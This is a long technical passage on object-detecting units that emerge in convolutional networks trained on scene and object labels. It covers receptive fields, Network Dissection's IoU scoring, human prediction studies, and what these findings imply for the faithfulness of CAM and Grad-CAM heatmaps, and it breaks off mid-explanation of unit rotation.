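# Object detectors that emerge in convolutional networks, and what they mean for activation-based explanations

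## Units, activation maps and the heatmaps built from them

A convolutional neural network is a computer model for images. It applies small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each category. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, which were first developed for language processing, have since taken over, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, from the online book Dive into Deep Learning, still describes both designs as cornerstones of the field.

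When engineers train a convolutional network only to name the scene or the main object in a picture, some of its filters come to respond to particular objects, such as beds or dogs, although nobody marked those objects in the training pictures. Researchers call these filters object detectors. One family of explanation methods adds up the responses of a network's filters to make a heatmap of the parts of the picture that supported a prediction. The best known of these methods are class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalisation, Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) ranks the family among the most widely used visual explanations. How much the heatmaps can be trusted depends partly on what the filters respond to.

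The example throughout is an imaginary picture of a bedroom. A bed fills the lower left, a lamp stands on a side table next to it, and there is a window in the right-hand wall. The picture's only annotation is the label "bedroom".

### How a filter produces an activation map

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. In an operation called convolution, the network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. The weights stay the same at every location, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) stress in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, so a filter matches the same pattern anywhere in the picture.

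Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives a small example of a filter that works as a detector. The image is six pixels high and eight wide, with the four middle columns black (value 0) and the rest white (value 1). The filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. Over two equal pixels the products cancel and the output is 0. Where white changes to black, from left to right, the output is 1, and where black changes to white it is −1. The result is a grid of zeros with one column of 1s and one column of −1s, which mark the two vertical edges of the black block. A non-zero value shows that an edge is present, and its position in the grid shows where. If the image is turned on its side, every output is 0, because this filter detects only vertical edges.

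The weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand. In the same chapter, the filter starts with random weights and is given the image and the desired output grid. Ten small corrections then bring the weights close to 1 and −1. Training a full network uses similar small corrections, but the only target is the label at the end, so no individual filter has a desired output of its own.

Real filters are somewhat bigger. A colour picture has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and a filter spans all three. In Li and colleagues' example, a filter five pixels square passes over a colour picture 32 pixels square. The filter has 75 weights and an added constant, and its output is a 28-by-28 grid, with one value for each position where it fits. Six filters give six grids. A filter in the next layer spans all six, so it matches combinations of the patterns that the earlier filters matched.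 Between layers, the network usually replaces negative values with zero. In the edge example, this would keep the white-to-black edge and delete the other one.

A *unit* is one such learned filter, applied at every position. Its *activation map* is the grid of values it outputs for one picture. Many papers call the unit a "channel" or "neuron" and the activation map a "feature map".

### What happens to position in the deeper layers

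Activation maps get smaller in later layers. A network may move its filters two or more pixels at a time, or it may pool, which usually means replacing each small block of values with its largest value. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used the AlexNet design, in which the maps shrink from 55 by 55 values in the first layer to 27 by 27, then 13 by 13, and finally 6 by 6. The last of these layers has 256 units, so its output for one photograph is 256 grids of 36 numbers each.

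As the grid shrinks, each number in it depends on a larger part of the picture. With two layers of 2×2 filters, for example, one value in the second layer depends on four values in the first, which together depend on nine pixels. A unit's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect its value at one position. In AlexNet, the receptive field grows from 19 pixels on a side after the first pooling step to 195 after the last, which is most of the input's width.

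These figures describe the *theoretical* receptive field, which can be calculated from the sizes and step lengths of the filters without running the network. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated it for twelve designs in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and the largest in the list exceeds 3,000. In the newer designs, it usually covers the entire input picture. But pixels near the centre of the field influence the unit more than pixels at the rim, because they reach it by more paths. The region with substantial influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) call this region the effective receptive field in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

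The rough layout of the picture survives these steps. If a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to the bed, its 36 values are high toward the lower left of the grid and near zero elsewhere. If the bed were on the right of the picture, the high values would be on the right of the grid. Shifting the input shifts the output, a property called translation equivariance. Laying an activation map over a photograph is informative only because of this property.

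Positions in the final grid correspond only loosely to places in the picture. In all twelve of the designs that Araujo, Norris and Sim list, neighbouring positions have receptive fields whose centres lie 32 pixels apart, so the grid cannot record a shift of a few pixels as a change of position. The fields also overlap heavily. In AlexNet they are 195 pixels wide, so a pixel in the middle of the picture falls inside the theoretical receptive fields of all 36 positions in the last grid. A high value at the position over the pillow therefore shows that something in a wide area around the pillow raised the unit's output. The architecture does not guarantee that the cause was at the centre of that area, though it often may have been.

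AlexNet's final layers are fully connected, and they lose the layout altogether. Every output there depends on every value of every map, so the result is a list of 4,096 numbers with no positions attached. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a network made only of such layers would reach exactly the same accuracy if one scrambled the pixels of every training picture in the same way and retrained it. People who want to locate something in a picture therefore usually use the last convolutional layer, where the units have the widest receptive fields that still come with a position.

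### What the labels contain

The network computes one number for each class, the *class score*, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The bedroom picture, for example, gets one score for "bedroom" and another for "kitchen". The difference between scores and probabilities matters for explanations because the probability of "bedroom" can rise when the evidence for a kitchen weakens, whereas the score for "bedroom" is computed before any comparison with the other classes.

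In training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the label, calculates which way to change each weight in the network to make the right label more probable, and changes all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times across a very large set of pictures. A filter that responds a little more strongly to beds than to other things helps to separate bedrooms from kitchens, so the corrections tend to strengthen that response, even though the algorithm never checks whether the filter fires on a bed.

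Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe two kinds of annotation. An image-level label records only whether a class is present, as in "there are cars in this image". An object-level annotation adds a tight box around each object, for instance giving a screwdriver's centre point and its width and height in pixels. Boxes take far more labour. Russakovsky and colleagues judged it infeasible to mark the locations of all the objects in more than a million pictures. Each picture in their classification task has one label from a thousand object categories.

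The phrase "without explicit supervision", common in writing about emergent detectors, has a limited meaning. The networks were trained with plenty of labels, but none for the things their units came to detect, and the size of this gap depends on the dataset. ImageNet contains pictures of dogs labelled "dog", so if a unit in a network trained on it responds to dogs, training supplied the category but not the position. The scene network that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2014 was trained with labels for kinds of places, not objects, so a bed unit in that network is more surprising because its category appears nowhere in the labels. The labels still provide indirect guidance, since they sort the pictures in a way that makes beds informative. Scene categories depend heavily on the objects they contain. The paper gives the example of a bedroom, which consists of a bed, a side table, a lamp and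 a cabinet, together with walls, floor and ceiling.

### From activation maps to a heatmap

An activation-based explanation is a heatmap laid over a picture to show which regions supported a given class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps. The reasoning is that each unit presumably responds to some visual pattern, so its activation map shows where in the picture that pattern is present. Because patterns can count for or against a class, the method weights each map by how much its unit matters to the class. It then adds the weighted maps position by position and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

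A last layer with only three units, responding to beds, lamps and stoves, would produce three maps of the bedroom photograph. For the class "bedroom", the bed map would get a large positive weight, the lamp map a small positive one and the stove map a negative one. The weighted sum would be highest at the lower left, slightly raised around the side table and flat elsewhere, so the finished heatmap would show a red patch over the bed. The maps depend only on the picture, so they would stay the same for the class "living room", but their weights would change and produce a different heatmap. CAM takes its weights from the final layer of the classifier, while Grad-CAM calculates them from how sensitive the class score is to each map. Eshghi and colleagues observe that most later methods differ in how they estimate the weights and in which layer supplies the maps.

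The soft outline of the red patch comes from stretching a very coarse grid over the photograph, so it does not show exactly where the bed ends. The maps can also be added together whatever their units respond to. A patch over the bed could come from a single bed unit with a large weight, or from forty units that respond to folds in cloth, pale surfaces and horizontal edges, none of them an object detector. A convincing heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network contains object detectors. A network with excellent detectors can still produce a misleading heatmap if the weights are wrong.

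### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged separately on its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave these definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for language models, where the highlighted items are words, but they also apply to images.

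In the bedroom photograph, a red patch over the bed is highly plausible, since most people would point there if asked how they recognized the room. Whether the patch is faithful depends on what the network used, which can't be determined from the photograph. The "bedroom" score may have depended on the bed, or it may have depended on the curtains because most bedrooms in the training set had similar ones. If it depended on the curtains, the patch over the bed is plausible but wrong, and a patch over the curtains would look like a mistake by the explanation method even though it correctly showed the network's shortcut. Eshghi and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut.

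Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model, and if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

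Explanations can help people work better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

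The same caution applies to a very common check for images, which measures whether the heatmap falls on the object that a person has outlined. The outline records where the object is, but the evidence a model relies on is internal and, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes, need not coincide with that region. If a network recognises bedrooms by their curtains, a faithful heatmap will score lower on this check than one that wrongly highlights the outlined object.

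Faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a critic can always find a case where it fails. They ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Reading a heatmap as a list of important regions means assuming that each region contributes independently of the others. If the network scores "bedroom" highly only when a bed and a window appear together, a map that assigns one number to each place cannot show that dependence.

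Evidence is therefore needed on three questions about emergent detectors and heatmaps. The first is whether units detect objects or respond to something that often accompanies them, such as pillows or striped cloth. The second is whether the network uses those units to compute a class score, since a unit could track beds perfectly while later layers give its output almost no weight. The third is whether a heatmap made from the units' activation maps shows what the network used. Even if a unit does detect beds and strongly affects the score for "bedroom", the heatmap could be wrong because the method weights the maps badly or because a high value at one location is caused by something elsewhere in the unit's wide receptive field.

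## What people found when they looked at single units

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can run many pictures through the network and look for what the ones that activate the unit most have in common. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in 2013 with a network trained on ImageNet. They also developed a way to trace a high activation back to the pixels that caused it, and in the later layers those pixels often outlined parts of objects. A year earlier, Quoc Le and colleagues had trained a very large network on unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos and found one unit that responded to human faces and another to cats. Neither group counted how many of a network's units responded in this way.

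### Two networks with the same design

Zhou and colleagues made such a count in their 2014 study of scene networks, which compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One was trained to identify the main object in 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, using 1,000 categories, and its top prediction was correct for 57.4% of test pictures. The other was trained to identify the kind of place in 2.4 million pictures from the Places database, using 205 categories, and its top prediction was correct for 50.0%. Because the networks shared a design, differences between their units come mainly from the training pictures and labels.

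These differences appear only in the later layers. The researchers ran about 200,000 pictures through both networks, roughly half of single objects and half of scenes, and listed the 100 pictures that activated each layer most. At the second pooling step, object pictures made up 55% of the list for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the classifier, the figures were 78% and 24%.

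Before examining single units, Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of a picture the scene network relied on. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss least lowered the score for the correct class, until the network got the picture wrong. This left roughly the smallest part of the picture that the network needed to classify it correctly. They then did the same with photographs in which people had already outlined and named every object, so they could count which objects remained. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore pictures, and paintings in 81% of art gallery pictures.

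Size alone does not explain the result for beds, since a wall often covers as much of a bedroom photograph as the bed does but survived far less often. The experiment tested the network as a whole, so it shows that the region of the bed usually held information the network needed, but not which units detected it.

### How much of the picture a unit depends on

To see what a unit responds to, one must also know which part of the picture affects it. The theoretical receptive field is too large to be a good guide, so Zhou and colleagues measured the region that mattered in practice. They took the pictures that activated a unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11-pixel patch of random pixels. The spots were 3 pixels apart. If covering a spot changed the unit's activation a lot, the unit depended on that spot. The researchers mapped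 these changes for each picture, centred each map on the position where the unit had responded most strongly, and averaged the maps.

The measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, and the gap widened with depth. The table gives the side length of the fields in pixels, averaged over the units in each layer.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
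|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling (pool5) | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At the last pooling step, the measured field covers about a seventh of the theoretical area. Heatmaps are therefore more plausible guides to location than the theoretical figures suggest, because a high value over the pillow usually depends on something fairly near the pillow. They are still imprecise, since the average field is 72 pixels wide and grid positions are only 32 pixels apart, and the units varied considerably around that average. The method can also miss evidence. If either of two bedposts is enough to activate a unit, covering one at a time changes little, and neither bedpost shows up on the map.

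### Naming what each unit responds to

To make the count, Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 pictures that activated it most, with the active region of each highlighted. The worker named the common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, surfaces and regions, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three pictures with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit an answer.

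A unit's *precision* is the share of its pictures that fit the theme. If 48 of 60 pictures show lamps, the precision is 80%. When Zhou and colleagues compared kinds of concept across layers, they kept only units with a precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer.

In both networks, the early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. Although none of the scene network's labels named an object, it had more object units than the object network. The object network had more units for object parts, especially in its fourth convolutional layer.

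Several units often responded to the same kind of object. At the last pooling step of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies, which fits the many animal categories in ImageNet. In the scene network, each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the people or what they were doing. A single unit's map can therefore miss a lamp that another unit would detect, which is one reason to combine many maps in a heatmap.

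Of the 256 units in that layer of the scene network, 141 (55%) detected objects and 115 did not. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training had not finished shaping the 115, or that they represented textures and parts that complement the objects. A heatmap that adds up all 256 maps therefore mixes responses to objects with responses to other things.

The worker chose the name after seeing the pictures and then judged how well the same pictures fitted it. A theme found in 60 pictures may not hold for the next 60, and the precision figures do not measure whether it does. Later studies of selectivity also criticised the precision measure for leaving out all the weaker responses. The original research group has since replaced the workers' judgements with pixel-level labels in a method called Network Dissection.

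### Why some objects get units and others do not

The simplest explanation for a bed unit is that beds are common in the training pictures. Another is that units form for objects that help to tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues compared the two explanations using 8,220 photographs from the same 205 kinds of place. People had outlined and named the objects in these photographs.

The number of units that detected each kind of object had a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect) with how often that object appeared in the photographs. It had a higher correlation, 0.84, with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative object for recognising the scene.

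The result fits the way training works, since walls appear in almost every indoor photograph but do little to distinguish bedrooms from kitchens. However, the evidence is only two correlations in one network. A more direct test would be to retrain the network with labels that beds don't help predict and check whether the bed units disappear.

### A stricter test with parts of objects

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, were sceptical of claims based on a few striking pictures. They looked for units that detect parts of objects, such as wheels, heads and ears, and checked every response instead of only the strongest. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then on pictures with a box drawn around each object, so it had more information about location than the networks Zhou and colleagues studied.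 The test pictures were marked with the positions of 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes.

The researchers treated each unit as a part detector. Every peak in its activation map counted as a detection at that place, and the peak's height was the detection's score. A detection was correct if its box matched the marked part with an intersection over union of at least 0.4, meaning that the two boxes' shared area was at least 40% of the total area they covered. The researchers measured each unit's performance by average precision, a score up to 100 that is higher when a unit finds many examples of the part with few false alarms.

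They also made the task much easier. They used a fitted correction to turn the large square receptive field into a box of the right size and shape for the part, and they searched for the combination of units that detected each part best. They gave the network only the inside of each object's box, from pictures already used to train it.

Even so, the best single unit in the last convolutional layer averaged only 19.0 over the 105 parts, and the best combination averaged 24.2. Without the box correction, the single-unit average fell to 6.1. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its best combination scored above 30, a threshold they called generous. Thirty-four parts passed. A single unit reached 58.2 for people's heads. For horses, the best combination scored 72.3 on the torso and 6.6 on the ear.

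Seventy-one parts met a looser criterion, which required only that a combination detect more than half the examples of a part, regardless of false alarms. Many units therefore respond to wheels or wings, but they also respond to enough other things that their activation is weak evidence of either.

The same researchers also had two expert annotators look at the ten pictures of a given object class that activated a unit most, and judge whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts emerged instead of 34. The gap comes largely from the choice of pictures. Ten strong responses can all fall on wheels while hundreds of weaker ones, which the annotators would never see, fall on headlights and road signs. The detection score includes all of these responses and also requires an accurate box.

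Viewing the strongest responses can therefore show that a unit responds to wheels, but not that it responds only to wheels or that it responds to most wheels. Sixty pictures are also a small sample, just 0.03% of a collection of 200,000, the size that Zhou and colleagues used to measure receptive fields.

The annotators also found that, for an average object class, only 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of that class. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, mostly colours, textures, pieces of a part or several parts together. The rest showed no consistent theme. The 7% is not directly comparable with the 55% of object units in the scene network, because the annotators judged every unit separately for each of the 16 classes. A unit that detects only dogs' heads would count as a part detector for dogs but could fail for the other 15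 classes. If every unit detected a part of exactly one class, the average would be one sixteenth, or about 6%. Some units counted for several classes, so fewer than all the units detected parts, but the 7% does not mean that the other 93% respond to no part of any object.

Some of the units that passed had a different theme for each class. One responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The three may share a visual pattern that people have no word for. If they don't, the unit is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. A worker who saw only its strongest responses might have called it a wheel detector.

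The study's findings on the effect of training match the earlier count. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the detection test on the Places scene network, the best combinations averaged 18.1, compared with 23.2 for an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet labels. Scene training seems to produce units for whole objects, and object training produces more units for their parts, which is roughly what each task requires.

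They also found that useful parts were more likely to emerge. To measure usefulness, they blacked out a part and recorded how far the score for the object's class fell. The drop correlated at 0.65 with how well the units detected the part. Large parts also emerged more often (0.70), but size and usefulness are so strongly correlated (0.87) that their effects are hard to separate. Wheels and people's heads are the best evidence that usefulness matters apart from size, because the network detects them well even though they cover only about a fifth of the object.

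Pictures alone cannot show whether the later layers use a unit. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, distinguishes explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how it affects the output, and notes that the two need different tests. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested the effect on the output by setting one unit's map to zero at a time. On average, only 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference to the score of a given class. Of these, 40% responded to a recognisable part of the object, compared with 7% of all units. The average class score was 69.2 with every unit intact. It fell by 48.6 points when the important units were zeroed together, and by 28.8 when the other units, about 247, were zeroed.

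The units that matter most for a class include far more part detectors than a random sample does, which could explain why early inspections gave such a favourable impression. This is also somewhat reassuring for heatmaps, since methods that weight each map by its importance to the class will tend to favour the recognisable units, although the unrecognisable ones still contributed a good deal to the score.

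### Guessing which picture activates a unit

A better test of whether someone understands a unit is to ask them to predict how it will respond to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test with units from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants in the main version saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, and had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

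Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the examples were photographs, and in 82% when they were synthetic images, which a computer produces by adjusting an image until the unit's activation is very high. Without examples, they scored close to chance. Photographs worked better even though synthetic images were popular because they were supposed to isolate what a unit responds to. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that the method's promoters had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

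The 92% score is close to a best case, as Borowski and colleagues intended. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, so participants never had to judge a moderate response. When the researchers reviewed the trials, they were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and they could not say how participants had done it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task with more than 1,900 people on 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. It did not improve with larger networks or training sets, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

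Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. The examples still came from the extremes, but the new pictures came from slightly further in, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples, and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. They also found that the activations formed a single smooth hump, with no separate group of very strong responses. A separate group might have meant that a unit responded to beds at its very highest values and to something else just below, which would have made the harder test unfair. The experiment is strong evidence that a label based on top pictures describes only a small part of what a unit does. A heatmap uses the whole activation map, including the moderate values.

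The easy version of the task also overstates what people understand. If the weak examples are all monkeys and one of the new pictures shows a monkey, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants chose correctly in 60% of trials for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Part of the score in this kind of experiment therefore comes from elimination, and how much depends on the network.

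Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to block the shortcut in an earlier study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, by taking weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones. Accuracy for single units in ResNet-50 fell only slightly, from 78.8% to 76.2%, so people do recognise something in most units. But the researchers thought they had only partly removed the shortcut.

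They mainly asked whether a single unit is the right thing to look at. For each of 80 units, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and recorded the activations of the whole layer. They then split these into ten recurring combinations of units and kept the one that was most often the strongest. Participants did the guessing task with either the single unit or the combination. In ResNet-50, they were right in 76.2% of trials for units and 85.1% for combinations. In VGG16, another convolutional network, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The combinations affected the class score at least as much as the units did, so they were clearer without being less relevant to the output.

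The advantage of combinations grew in deeper layers, which are the ones that heatmaps normally use. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly finds that, in AlexNet, explanations based on single units are less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the combinations along which the activations vary most. AlexNet is also the design in which Zhou and colleagues counted their object detectors. A single unit that detects an object may therefore show only part of a pattern that the network spreads over several units. A heatmap that adds up many activation maps could in principle capture such a pattern if its weights match the combination.

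Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures the visual similarity between the new pictures and the examples. Its scores for single units correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The program was also used to select units predicted to be very easy or very hard, and people who then did the task largely confirmed the predictions. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, it showed that more accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to understand. Because the program imitates the easy version of the task, it also fails to test moderate responses.

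In all these experiments, participants say which picture activates a unit but not where in the picture it responds. An object detector should indicate both. In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested location, though only for vision transformers, and for features that a separate program had extracted from the activations of many units. Participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of similar size trained on broader data. Features that responded in small, compact regions were easier to locate. When participants described the features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score in the clicking task.

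## Scoring units against labelled pixels

A worker can name what a unit responds to by looking at sixty pictures. Measuring how closely the unit's activation map follows the outline of a bed requires a program, and images in which people have already marked every pixel that belongs to a bed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built such a test in *Network Dissection* and applied it to whole networks at once. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 count of object detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) is a longer account that adds more networks and a discussion of the method's biases.

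### From an activation map to a label

The test needs pictures in which people have labelled many kinds of things, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one dataset called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). It covers 1,197 concepts, with 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Most labels follow the outline of the thing they name. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, and a program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

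The program runs all these pictures through the network and collects one unit's activation maps. It sets the unit's threshold at the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large outputs gain no advantage. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the maps are 13 by 13 before the final pooling step, so 0.5% is less than one position per picture on average. A good bed unit would therefore exceed its threshold at many positions in some bedroom pictures and at none in most other pictures.

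The map is much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges it to the size of the picture, filling in the values between grid positions gradually (bilinear interpolation). It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, which the program compares with the pixels labelled "bed":

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the label, summed over pictures) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them, summed over pictures)

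The program totals the intersection and the union across all the pictures before dividing, so activity in a picture with no bed lowers the score by adding only to the union. The program repeats the comparison for every concept and names the unit after the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so fifteen building detectors add only one to the count.

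### How strict the cut is

The cut of 0.04 is much lower than the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required to accept a single detection of a part. The two numbers are hard to compare, though, because Network Dissection forces every unit to be active on the same small share of positions, whatever the size of the thing it detects.

Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 12.5% of them. The IoU is highest when the unit's whole mask lies inside the concept. The overlap is then 0.5% of the pixels and the union is 12.5%, so the IoU is 0.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.04. This does not exceed the IoU cutoff, so the unit would fail even if it fired only on this concept.

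For smaller concepts, a unit can reach the IoU cut of 0.04 despite many mistakes. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, so if the concept covers a share *c* and the two overlap on a share *o*, the IoU is *o* ÷ (0.5% + *c* − *o*). Setting this to 0.04 gives the smallest overlap that reaches the cut.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's mask that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept that the mask then covers |
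|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4.0% |

If lamps cover 2% of the pixels, a unit can thus count as a "lamp detector" even though four fifths of its strongest activity falls on other things. For a unit to count as a detector of something as large as a wall, nearly all of that activity may need to fall on walls. In every row of the table, a unit at the cut also misses more than nine tenths of the concept's area. The cut is still well above chance. A randomly scattered mask would have only 2% of its area on lamps, so the 19% required at the cut is nearly ten times the chance level, and the multiple is about eight or more for every size in the table. A unit that passes does tend to fire on its concept, but it may also fire on much else and miss most examples of the concept.

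All these figures assume that the unit's share and the concept's share refer to the same images. In Network Dissection they often do not, because the threshold comes from all of Broden, but the IoU for a concept uses only the pictures that have at least one label from the same category. If all of a unit's activity fell in a quarter of the pictures, and only that quarter had object labels, the unit would be active on 2% of the pixels there. The highest possible IoU with an object covering 12.5% of those pixels would then rise from 0.04 to 0.16. The maximum would fall if most of the unit's activity were in the other pictures. The assumption is nearly exact for colours because every picture has colour labels, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can hardly have a detector, however well a unit responds to it.

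The choice of 0.5% also affects the names units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied the percentage from 0.25% to 4%. With a mask narrower than 0.5%, the method missed some objects. With a wider mask, more units matched colours, textures and other general concepts. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a wide enough mask the best match for both was "brown". The name "horse" therefore describes only that unit's strongest activations; at lower activations, the unit responds to brown things in general.

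Changing the IoU threshold changes how many units in each network count as detectors, but Zhou and colleagues report that the networks keep the same ranking. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than the count for any single network.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the names Network Dissection gave to units in the scene-trained AlexNet. They saw 15 pictures with a unit's active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Workers had confirmed that a human-written description was valid for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For these units, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the names from Network Dissection. They accepted its names more often for objects (75%) than for textures (39%). In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of its names. Some disagreements seem to be about wording. For example,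 people called one unit a window detector, but the closest match in Broden was "chequered".

A good unit can also fail because Broden has no label for what it detects. Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, so a unit that found corners perfectly would have no match. A unit that detected the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair" because it would miss the rest of the chair. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the results. It notes that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, they match only about a quarter of Broden's concepts, and as many as 37 of them share the concept "airplane".

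A unit that passes the test may still respond to more than one kind of thing, because the program keeps only the best match for each unit. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

### Rotating the units

The scores made it possible to test whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that they are not. If so, almost any combination of units in a layer would respond to a meaningful pattern, and researchers would have found beds and lamps in single units only because they happened to check single units. The alternative is that training aligns concepts with single units.

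Bau and colleagues decided between these by rotating the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. The idea is easiest to see with two units, one for beds and one for lamps. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

first mixture = (bed + lamp) ÷ √2

second mixture = (lamp − bed) ÷ √2

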